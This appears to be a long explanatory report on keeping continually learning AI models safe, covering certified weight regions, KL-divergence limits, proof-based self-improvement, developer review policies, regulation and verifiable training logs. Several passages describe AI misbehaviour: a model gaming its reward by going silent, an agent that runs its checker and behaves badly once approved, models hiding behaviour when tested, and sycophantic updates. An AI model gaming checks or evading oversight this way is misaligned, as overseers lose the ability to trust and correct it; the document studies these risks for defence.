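$$[0.9,\,1.1]-[0.9,\,1.1]=[-0.2,\,0.2]$$

If the specification required the output to stay within 0.1 of zero, this box would fail the check even though every model in it meets the requirement. The method may reject a safe box in this way, but it never approves an unsafe one. In a deep network, though, the excess width builds up from layer to layer, adding to the real sensitivity shown in the chain example.

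### Finding a region and staying in it

To find a large box $T$, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a *primal-dual* search, based on the expression

$$|T|+\lambda\Big(\delta-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T,x_i,y_i)\Big)$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the box, $\phi_{\text{IBP}}$ is the worst score that the interval calculation allows on example $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty for breaking the specification. The software alternates between adjusting the edges of the box to increase the expression and adjusting $\lambda$. While the average worst-case score is above $\delta$, $\lambda$ rises until pulling the edges in increases the expression. When the average is below $\delta$, $\lambda$ falls and the box can grow.

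Accuracy changes in jumps, so gradient steps can't optimize it directly. The search instead uses the probability that the model assigns to the correct class, but the final certificate uses the actual accuracy.

The largest boxes were not the most useful. Late in the search, the box grew mainly along weights that hardly affected the output, while the weights that mattered for the next task had almost no room to change. The researchers therefore save several boxes during the search and choose among them when new training begins.

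To keep an update inside a box, the software moves any weight outside its range to the nearest edge, which is called *projection*. In the two-weight chain, an update to $(0.6,\,0.6)$ would give an output of 0.36. Projection moves it to $(0.71,\,0.71)$, which gives 0.50. An update to $(0.5,\,1.2)$ would give an acceptable 0.6, but projection changes it too, because 0.5 is outside the box. When the model has several earlier tasks to protect, its weights must stay where all their boxes overlap. If the developer has kept some of the old data, the software can also compute a new box around the current weights.

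The specification concerns all inputs of a certain kind, while the calculation uses a sample of $N$. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues correct for this with Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the average worst-case score on the sample must satisfy

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\phi_{\text{IBP}}(T,x_i,y_i)\le\delta-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

to give confidence $1-\beta$. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points, so a certificate of 90% accuracy requires every model in the box to be right on at least 91.2% of the sample.

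An example counts as correct only if every model in the box gets it right. One sample therefore covers any number of later updates that stay in the box, whereas ordinary sampling has to start again after each update. However, the sample must be drawn separately from the one the search used to shape the box. The correction also works poorly for rare failures, because reducing the margin to 0.1 percentage points takes about 1.5 million examples.

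### What the experiments certified

The experiments varied in how much of the network could change:

| Experiment | What later training could change | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Split-MNIST: handwritten digits, two at a time | The whole network, with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer | Nothing |
| Split-CIFAR: photographs, two classes at a time | The classifier on top | An 18-layer image network |
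| Hate speech in six datasets | One linear layer | The language model that turned each text into a vector |
| Sentiment in several languages | One linear layer | The language model that turned each text into a vector |

For Split-CIFAR, the main text describes the classifier as a single linear layer, while the appendix describes a small multi-layer network.

On Split-MNIST, the method was generally competitive with approaches that offer no guarantee, such as elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights. All the methods did well when given the pair of digits an image came from, but they got worse as tasks accumulated when they had to choose among all the digits seen so far.

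The guarantee can make learning very difficult. In one Split-MNIST test of this harder kind, a model confined to an ordinary box reached only 20% accuracy on its second pair of digits. Using data from the second pair to choose 82.5% of the weights to freeze in advance raised this to 73%, though results varied widely between runs. Choices made without that data never got above 39%. A developer adding a planned language may well have suitable data, but an assistant that learns from its users has no advance sample of what they will teach it.

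The hate-speech tests used vectors from five companies' models. For each, the researchers trained a linear layer on one dataset, certified a minimum accuracy on it, and trained the layer further on five others. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than without the restriction, but the certified minimums were often high enough to be useful. The multilingual tests started from a classifier trained on English and gave similar results. These results are encouraging, but the language models themselves never changed. A single linear layer is also the easiest case for interval bounds, because excess width can't build up across layers.

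An earlier method, InterContiNet, also keeps weights in boxes (Wołczyk, Piczak and colleagues, 2022, *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints*). It trains the network on a task, then shrinks the box until the worst-case accuracy within it reaches a chosen share of the actual accuracy. The box for each later task must fit inside the one before, so the guarantee still holds after later updates. If the network gets 95.3% of a set of examples right and the share is 95%, it will continue to get at least 90.5% of that set right.

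On the harder form of Split-MNIST, InterContiNet reached a final accuracy of 40.7%. Elastic weight consolidation reached 18.9%, and Learning without Forgetting, which tries to preserve the old network's outputs but offers no guarantees, reached 49.4%. InterContiNet trailed Learning without Forgetting by more on photographs, with 72.6% against 93.0%, even though the network was told which pair of classes to choose from.

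InterContiNet's guarantee covers only the training examples, and its box can shrink to nothing over a long series of tasks. In tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the method was prone to this collapse and very sensitive to its settings. They also mention *HINT* (2024), which uses a second network to generate the ranges, but don't consider it strictly sound because there is no hard limit on how much that second network can change.

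*Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) assumes a limit on how much of the training data an attacker could alter and computes a region containing all the weights that training could then produce. Computing the exact set of weights is intractable for large models, so the method uses a region that is larger than necessary.

For language models, some developers use projection without a proof of safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a method called SafeLoRA, which defines a "safety subspace" from the difference in a model's weights before and after safety training. If an adapter's update differs too much from that subspace, SafeLoRA projects the update onto it. This may help preserve refusals, but it doesn't establish that every point in the subspace is safe.

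### Limiting how far the outputs move

A developer could instead limit the KL divergence between the output distributions of the updated model $\pi$ and the tested model $\pi_0$, since changes in outputs predicted forgetting better than changes in weights did. This limit works on a full-sized language model, but it protects against rare failures much less than it might seem.

To see why, divide all possible replies into failures and everything else. Grouping replies together can never increase the divergence, so if the tested model fails with probability $p$ and the updated one with probability $q$,

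$$q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\;\le\;D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

When $p$ is tiny and $q$ is small, the left side is close to $q\,(\ln(q/p)-1)$. If $p$ is one in a million and the limit is 0.01 nats (the unit of divergence for natural logarithms), $q$ can reach about 0.00157, where $\ln(q/p)\approx7.36$ and $0.00157\times6.36\approx0.01$. The failure can therefore become about 1,600 times as common, with a probability of roughly 0.16%, without exceeding the limit.

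| Probability in the tested model | Highest probability allowed by 0.01 nats |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.0001% | 0.16% |
| 0.1% | 0.82% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 57% |

Common behaviour is fairly safe, since no event's probability can change by more than about 7 percentage points. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that impossible events also stay impossible. But a language model gives nearly every possible reply some small probability, which means few failures are strictly impossible. To keep the probability of the one-in-a-million failure below one in 100,000, the limit would have to be about 0.000014 nats.

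KL divergence depends on the order of the two models. Shenfeld and colleagues mainly measured $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, with the original model first. A limit of 0.01 nats on that quantity would still allow the updated model to fail 1% of the time in a way the tested model never did.

A model's distance from the tested version can also exceed the sum of the individual update steps, which is another reason to compare each version with the tested model. Suppose one update raises the rate of the rare failure from one in a million to 0.16%, and the next raises it to 0.99%. Each version is within 0.01 nats of the one before, but the final model is about 0.08 nats from the tested one, four times the sum of the two steps.

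Averaging over prompts can also hide large changes. An update that changes the model's responses to one prompt in 1,000 by 10 nats, and leaves the rest alone, has an average change of 0.01 nats. A change of 10 nats is enough to turn a reply that the tested model gave once in 22,000 tries into one that the updated model always gives.

Cohen and colleagues tested a generous limit by training Mixtral, an open language model, to play a teacher whose reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded. They built the limit into the network so that training could not exceed it. With a limit of 20 nats for a 256-token conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral. A GPT-3.5 judge preferred the original model's conversations 89% of the time.

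Switching to silence used much of the 20 nats, but staying silent used very little. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should limit the total divergence over a conversation instead of the divergence per token, since 0.01 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. A budget of 20 nats is far looser than 0.01 nats, so the experiment provides little evidence about very tight limits, though such limits may leave a model little room to learn.

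Cohen and colleagues also argue, on theoretical grounds, that in unfamiliar situations a base model gives some probability to things that the people whose text it imitates would never do. Reinforcement learning can find and amplify those possibilities while staying close to the base model. They propose limiting divergence from a more cautious imitator instead, one that asks for help when it is unsure, but nobody knows how to build a practical version of it.

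### Certificates for language models

Several papers from 2026 prove results about fine-tuned language models. Most use *PAC-Bayes bounds*, which give an upper limit on how much worse a model does on new examples than on its training examples, if both come from the same source. An update that can adjust fewer numbers can memorise less, so the bound is tighter.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) gives a bound for LoRA adapters on models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{q/N}$, where $q$ is the number of adapter weights and $N$ is the number of examples. Ignoring constants, a rank-8 adapter for one large matrix has about 65,000 weights and needs 6.5 million examples to bring the bound down to 0.1, while an update with a single adjustable number needs 100 examples. For this reason, *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable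 Rewards* (2026) uses a kind of adapter that can compress everything the model learns into a few numbers, or even one.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies such bounds to safety judges, models like Llama Guard that classify text as safe or unsafe. On a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model, a very compact adapter gave the tightest certificate on all four benchmarks, and standard LoRA gave a much looser one.

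This guarantee is useful for a judge, whose safety task is to classify text correctly, but it would be much less useful for an assistant. If the assistant trained on bug fixes, the bound would show that it fixes new bugs about as well as the ones in its training data, but not whether it still refuses to write malware. Each certificate also covers training that has already happened, whereas a locally invariant domain covers updates in advance.

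*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that a model gives a harmful reply to a given prompt. The method searches the tree of possible replies, steering towards harmful ones, and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. The total is a proven lower bound, because any harmful replies the search missed could only increase it. This can prove a minimum probability of harm even when harmful replies are too rare to appear in ordinary samples. Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound, which the paper derives from sampling, so it holds only with a chosen level of confidence.

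*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) changes the training to limit harm on individual prompts rather than only on average. Even when half of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, the resulting models produced about as little harm as before fine-tuning. This measured result does not prove that the next update will be as safe.

### What the proofs leave out

Nobody has a mathematical definition of harmlessness. Nazeri and colleagues define harm as whatever an "oracle" labels harmful, and the oracle may be a list of banned words, another neural network or a human moderator. A proof based on an oracle can be correct and still miss harm that the oracle fails to label, such as malware with innocent-looking comments. Accuracy on labelled digits is a much better specification, which is one reason the successful proofs are about classifiers.

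Every certificate also assumes that inputs come from a particular distribution. A bound on refusals that holds for last year's malware requests doesn't cover a new way of phrasing them. The guarantee is an average, so an assistant that must refuse 99% of malware requests could meet the specification while answering every such request in one uncommon language. Continual learning makes safety harder to prove, because a model that gains an ability may need a specification that nobody thought to write.

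Scale is another problem. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say their method can in principle handle models of any size, but in deep networks the early layers may end up almost frozen. Language models have dozens of layers, and attention multiplies uncertain numbers by other uncertain numbers, which quickly widens the ranges. Updating only the last layer avoids most of this but limits what the model can learn. Nazeri and colleagues say existing verification methods don't readily apply to language models, partly because each randomly chosen token becomes part of the next input.

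### Machines that wait for a proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful. Its starting code includes a formal description of its hardware, software and goal, and a procedure that searches for proofs. The proof shows only that the rewrite is useful for that goal, so a proven improvement could still be harmful if the goal left out something people cared about.

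*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the successor to this idea, replaces proof with testing. It argues that proving most changes to an AI system beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, a new tool may help or hinder a coding agent, depending on the model and the task. The system has coding agents edit their own code, tests each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of working versions to build on. Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%.

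The language model inside the agents stayed frozen, so all the learning was in code that people could read. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in a sandbox and found no harmful behaviour, but they warn that repeated self-improvement could make misalignment worse if the tests leave out safety. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), later systems such as the Huxley-Gödel Machine continue this approach and judge agents by the performance of whole family lines.

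*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic check can be perfect for programs in general. For any checker that always finishes, an agent can propose a new version of itself that runs the checker on its own code, then behaves badly if the checker approves it and well if the checker rejects it. Any such checker must therefore approve some bad changes or reject some good ones, and adding randomness doesn't help.

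The argument applies only if the candidate can run the checker. An agent that rewrites its own code might be able to run it, but a fixed network with updated weights can't do so within a single pass. Projection into a box avoids approving bad updates, but only by also blocking many good ones. Setting a time limit on the evaluation also makes perfect checking possible, but only for the score within that limit. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which this score rises every time while the true score falls. Similarly, an agent tested on an hour's work could get better at the first hour and worse at everything after it.

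*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that is stricter than ordinary testing but weaker than proof. The system adopts a change only if it shows a statistically significant improvement. Each attempt uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, which keeps the chance of ever adopting a change that doesn't help below a set limit, such as 5%. In one of the paper's simulations, adopting every change that passed a quick test led to at least one such mistake in 76.5% of runs. The guarantee covers only the chosen score, and it holds only if the system can't modify the evaluator, its data or the record of the error allowance.

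## Who checks an update before it takes effect, and how can others confirm it?

A statistical gate like the one Wu and colleagues propose works only if the learning system can't alter it. Someone outside the system has to choose the tests, decide what counts as passing and keep the old version in case an update is approved by mistake. Software companies already do this for ordinary code, and most of the same steps suit a model that learns.

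### From new data to rollback

Suppose the coding assistant has collected a day of sessions and its developer wants to train on them.

The developer first screens the data. Filters remove openly harmful examples, and persona vectors can flag answers that would train the model to flatter users more. Screening misses lessons that no single example contains, and dangerous material that a user splits into harmless-looking pieces. If each user has a separate adapter, a malicious user controls all the data for their own adapter, but no other user receives it. If the developer isn't allowed to read a customer's code, software has to do all the screening.

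Next, the developer trains a copy while the old version goes on serving users. This catches failed training runs, such as one that leaves the model writing nonsense, and keeps an intact version to return to. Copies are much smaller with adapters. At two bytes per weight, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, and an adapter with 20 million weights takes up 40 megabytes.

The copy then has to pass tests, with limits that the developer set before seeing any results. If the limits allow the refusal rate for malware requests to fall by up to half a percentage point per update, twenty updates could all pass while the rate fell from 99% to 89%. A fixed minimum of 98% would block the third of those updates. Tests miss any fault that nobody thought to test for, and any behaviour that the model suppresses when it detects a test. If each customer has a separate adapter, the developer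 has to test every adapter, and may have to test the most heavily changed ones fully and the rest lightly.

A version that passes goes first to a small share of users. If a failure happens once in 10,000 requests, 30,000 requests give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Cursor's autocomplete model would receive that many from 1% of its traffic in about ten minutes. A trial release catches failures that users report or software can measure, but misses those that users enjoy, such as flattery, and those that take weeks to appear. This doesn't work when each user has a separate adapter. The developer could instead switch on the learning procedure for 1% of customers and examine their adapters after a month, before releasing it more widely.

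The developer continues monitoring after the full release to catch failures that were too rare to appear in the trial and problems that arise when people start making different kinds of requests. A single adapter produces little data, since a programmer who makes 100 requests a day needs a month to make 3,000. Pooling the data from all adapters would reveal a fault that many of them share, but could hide a serious failure in just one.

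If an update goes wrong, the last step is to roll it back. This limits how long the fault lasts, but it can't undo insecure code the assistant has already written. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the full rollback of the flattering GPT-4o update took about 24 hours, although a quick change to the system prompt had already reduced the harm. Cursor could release four more versions of Composer in those 24 hours. A developer who rolls back a continual learner therefore also has to pause the learning and set aside the data that caused the fault, or the restored model may learn the same fault again. Restoring one customer's adapter is easy, but if the fault is in the learning procedure, the developer has to find the last good version separately for each customer.

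Common training software supports only parts of this process. Of the 14 reinforcement learning frameworks that Zhang and colleagues compare, 13 can recover a training run after a crash, but only five have a mechanism for deciding whether to accept a new version. Large developers may have better tools of their own.

### Do developers' reviews cover small updates?

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, staff use and public release. According to a Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), each move between stages requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards. Before staff can use a model for real work, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easily software can monitor it, partly by replaying records of earlier coding work. It runs more evaluations before public release, and outside testers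 examine the most capable models. An internal Safety Advisory Group may check these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

OpenAI trains its frontier models without internet access because, as 日本時事新聞 reports, it doesn't think alignment alone can reliably prevent harm during research. After release, it depends more on alignment, automatic filters and later investigation. This arrangement assumes that learning happens mainly before release. A model that learned from the public would be training after release, when it is least contained.

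OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, which are comprehensive, evidence-backed arguments about a system's risks. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries.

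Nobody could write a full safety case every five hours. A developer could instead write one for the update procedure, arguing that its filters, tests and rollback keep every version within certain limits. The argument would have to cover versions that don't exist yet, so it would depend heavily on the forecasts and proofs in the last two sections.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks such as help with biological weapons, has the clearest statement on small updates. It covers every new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release, but covers an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. A fine-tuned version of a model that was below the policy's "High" risk threshold ordinarily needs no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe its capability has risen significantly.

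Not repeating every test is sensible for an occasional small update, since the full set would take a lot of work and rarely find anything. It works less well for a long series of updates. Each of 900 updates could bring a small, expected gain, and the policy doesn't specify how to add them up. Someone also has to run at least a few tests to discover an unexpected gain. The policy defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, so a gradual loss of honesty would probably fall outside it.

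The policy does cover significant changes in how a model is deployed, such as allowing users to fine-tune it, if earlier safety reports no longer apply as a result. Switching on continual learning would probably count, and the review would then happen once, at the start. OpenAI may change these rules, since it was rewriting the policy in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

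OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with laws in California and the European Union. Under the framework, OpenAI decides every six months whether to revise the safety reports on its most capable models. If a model were updated every five hours, each decision would cover about 900 updates. OpenAI will also revise a report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that further training, or something else, has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks. It may run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but it doesn't commit to doing so every time.

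One of the exceptions fits continual learning badly. At the six-monthly check, OpenAI considers an update to the report unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This is presumably meant to save work on a report that will soon be out of date. But a model that improves every day will always have a more capable version due within a month, so the exception could always apply.

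An alternative is to measure accumulated change instead of counting versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 moved toward this by requiring a new assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that a continual learner has no natural boundary between one version and the next. It suggests requiring a model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers examined, and evaluating it again if it drifts too far. It also suggests keeping the parts of a model that store safe behaviour separate from the parts that learn, although nobody has shown how to separate them reliably.

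Closer monitoring of every update is possible but takes a lot of extra computation. Constantin reports that OpenAI now runs classifiers on the activations for every token during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation. The weights change throughout such a run, so OpenAI presumably has to keep checking that the classifiers still work.

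### A plan that regulators approve in advance

Medical device law has the most developed model for this problem. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an authorised device. Since December 2022, the law has let manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan*. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application.

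The FDA's guidance of December 2024 for devices that use AI asks for three parts. The example here is an imaginary program that looks for skin cancer in photographs:

| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, whether it is automatic, and whether it applies to all devices or differs between sites | Retrain on photographs from two new cameras and update all devices together |
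| Modification protocol | How to collect data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks fixed in advance | Detect at least 90% of melanomas in 2,000 photographs kept out of training |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others | Retraining might reduce accuracy on the old cameras, so test those too |

If the retrained program detects only 88% of the melanomas, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The plan also doesn't cover changing the program to detect eczema. The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,000 entries in 2025, and only a small share of those devices have such a plan.

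The plan sets the pass marks before anyone has a commercial reason to lower them, and it can cover devices that learn separately at each hospital, the medical equivalent of separate adapters. But the skin cancer program has a single task, and doctors can establish the right answers. The FDA also expects a plan to list a limited number of specific changes. The coding assistant's developer could specify the update procedure, a minimum refusal rate and a maximum distance from the tested version, but couldn't list what users will teach the assistant.

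### European and Californian rules

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. A provider must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market, and again after any *substantial modification*. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

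Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation at the first assessment. How many changes this exempts depends on how precisely the provider has to describe them. "The system will adapt to each employer's preferences" would cover almost any change, while a list like the FDA's would exclude most of what a language model might learn.

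Article 15(4) requires providers to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence a learning system's future inputs. Hiring software that learns from which applicants do well in their jobs gets no data on how rejected applicants would have done, so it could get stuck in the same way as an autocomplete model that never shows some suggestions.

Under the Act's original schedule, these duties would apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in products that already need safety approval from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

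A general coding assistant is usually not a high-risk system, but the model behind it may fall under the Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Commission guidelines from July 2025 say that, as a rule of thumb, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Training an adapter on one team's code would use a tiny fraction of that compute, so it would fall below the threshold even if it greatly weakened the model's refusals.

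California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The Act doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers have to explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. OpenAI sets no numerical threshold in its framework. It applies its rule on updating reports after further training to models subject to the EU AI Act.

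### Is the running model the approved one?

A regulator that approves a model version, or a procedure for producing versions, needs to confirm that the company is using it. The usual tool is a *hash*, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. Changing one weight out of 70 billion gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. An evaluator can sign the hash of an approved checkpoint, and anyone with access to the weights can later check that they produce the same hash.

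A hash reveals whether a file has changed but not how much, so a continual learner fails the comparison after its first update. For test-time training with a reset, the evaluator can sign the starting weights and the update code, which both stay the same. For other learners, the developer needs a log in which every update has an entry:

$$h_t=H(h_{t-1},\,\theta_t,\,D_t,\,r_t)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\theta_t$ the new weights, $D_t$ the training data and $r_t$ the test results. Each hash depends on the one before, so changing an old entry would change all the later hashes, and an outsider who had kept one of those hashes would notice. The entries can contain hashes of the data instead of the data itself, so the developer can publish the log without revealing customers' code.

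Customers have a harder problem because they see only the model's replies, and a company could log one model and run another. Some chips can produce a signed statement of what software they have loaded, which helps if customers trust the chip's manufacturer. A *zero-knowledge proof* requires less trust. It lets a company prove that a reply came from weights with a certain hash without revealing the weights. *zkLLM* (2024) can produce such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow for every reply, but a customer could ask for proofs of a few replies chosen at random.

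### Checking the training itself

A log can be intact and still be false, because a developer could record one set of data and train on another. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed *proof-of-learning* to address this. The developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the data and settings for each stretch of training. A verifier then repeats some stretches and checks that each ends close to the next saved checkpoint.

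The verifier's result is usually close but not identical, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. The verifier therefore has to accept small differences, and researchers later found ways to forge records that stay within that tolerance. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) removes the rounding differences, so the verifier can demand an exact match. The largest model it tested was GPT-2, with 117 million parameters.

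Repeating a stretch of training takes about as much compute as running it the first time, and the verifier needs the training data. The developer would also need 140 terabytes of storage to save 1,000 full versions of the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 40 gigabytes for 1,000 versions of the adapter.

A verifier can save work by checking a random sample of updates. If a developer falsified 10 of 1,000 updates, checking about 260 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the developer falsified only one, the verifier would have to check 950 for the same chance. Sampling is therefore better at discouraging routine cheating than at finding a single bad update, which can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

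Zero-knowledge proofs of training let others verify an update without repeating the training or seeing the data. The developer proves that the recorded procedure turned the old weights into the new ones, using data with a certain hash. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), generating the proof took about 15 minutes per gradient step for an image network with 10 million parameters, using 16 images per step. At that speed, proving 1,000 steps takes more than ten days. The final proof is 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier can check it in 130 milliseconds regardless of the number of steps. *zkLoRA* (2025) applies similar methods to adapter training, with tests on language models of up to 13 billion parameters. Proving adapter training seems more promising for continual learning, where updates are often small and the base model stays fixed.

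These methods show which update a developer made, but not whether it was safe. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users would have passed all of them, because OpenAI trained the model it meant to train. A developer could also prove that the new weights passed a particular test without revealing the weights, but the proof would be only as informative as the test. Such a proof would not have revealed the flattery, because OpenAI had no test for it.

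Someone still has to judge whether the tests are the right ones, which requires access to the company. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants in its pilot, alongside Apollo Research. They will evaluate OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models, and the pilot's rules cover secure on-site work, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Assessors with enough access could compare a log with the data behind it, rerun a suspicious update and ask for a test the company had not thought of. The public would have to trust the assessors' account, but it would at least come from someone other than the developer.
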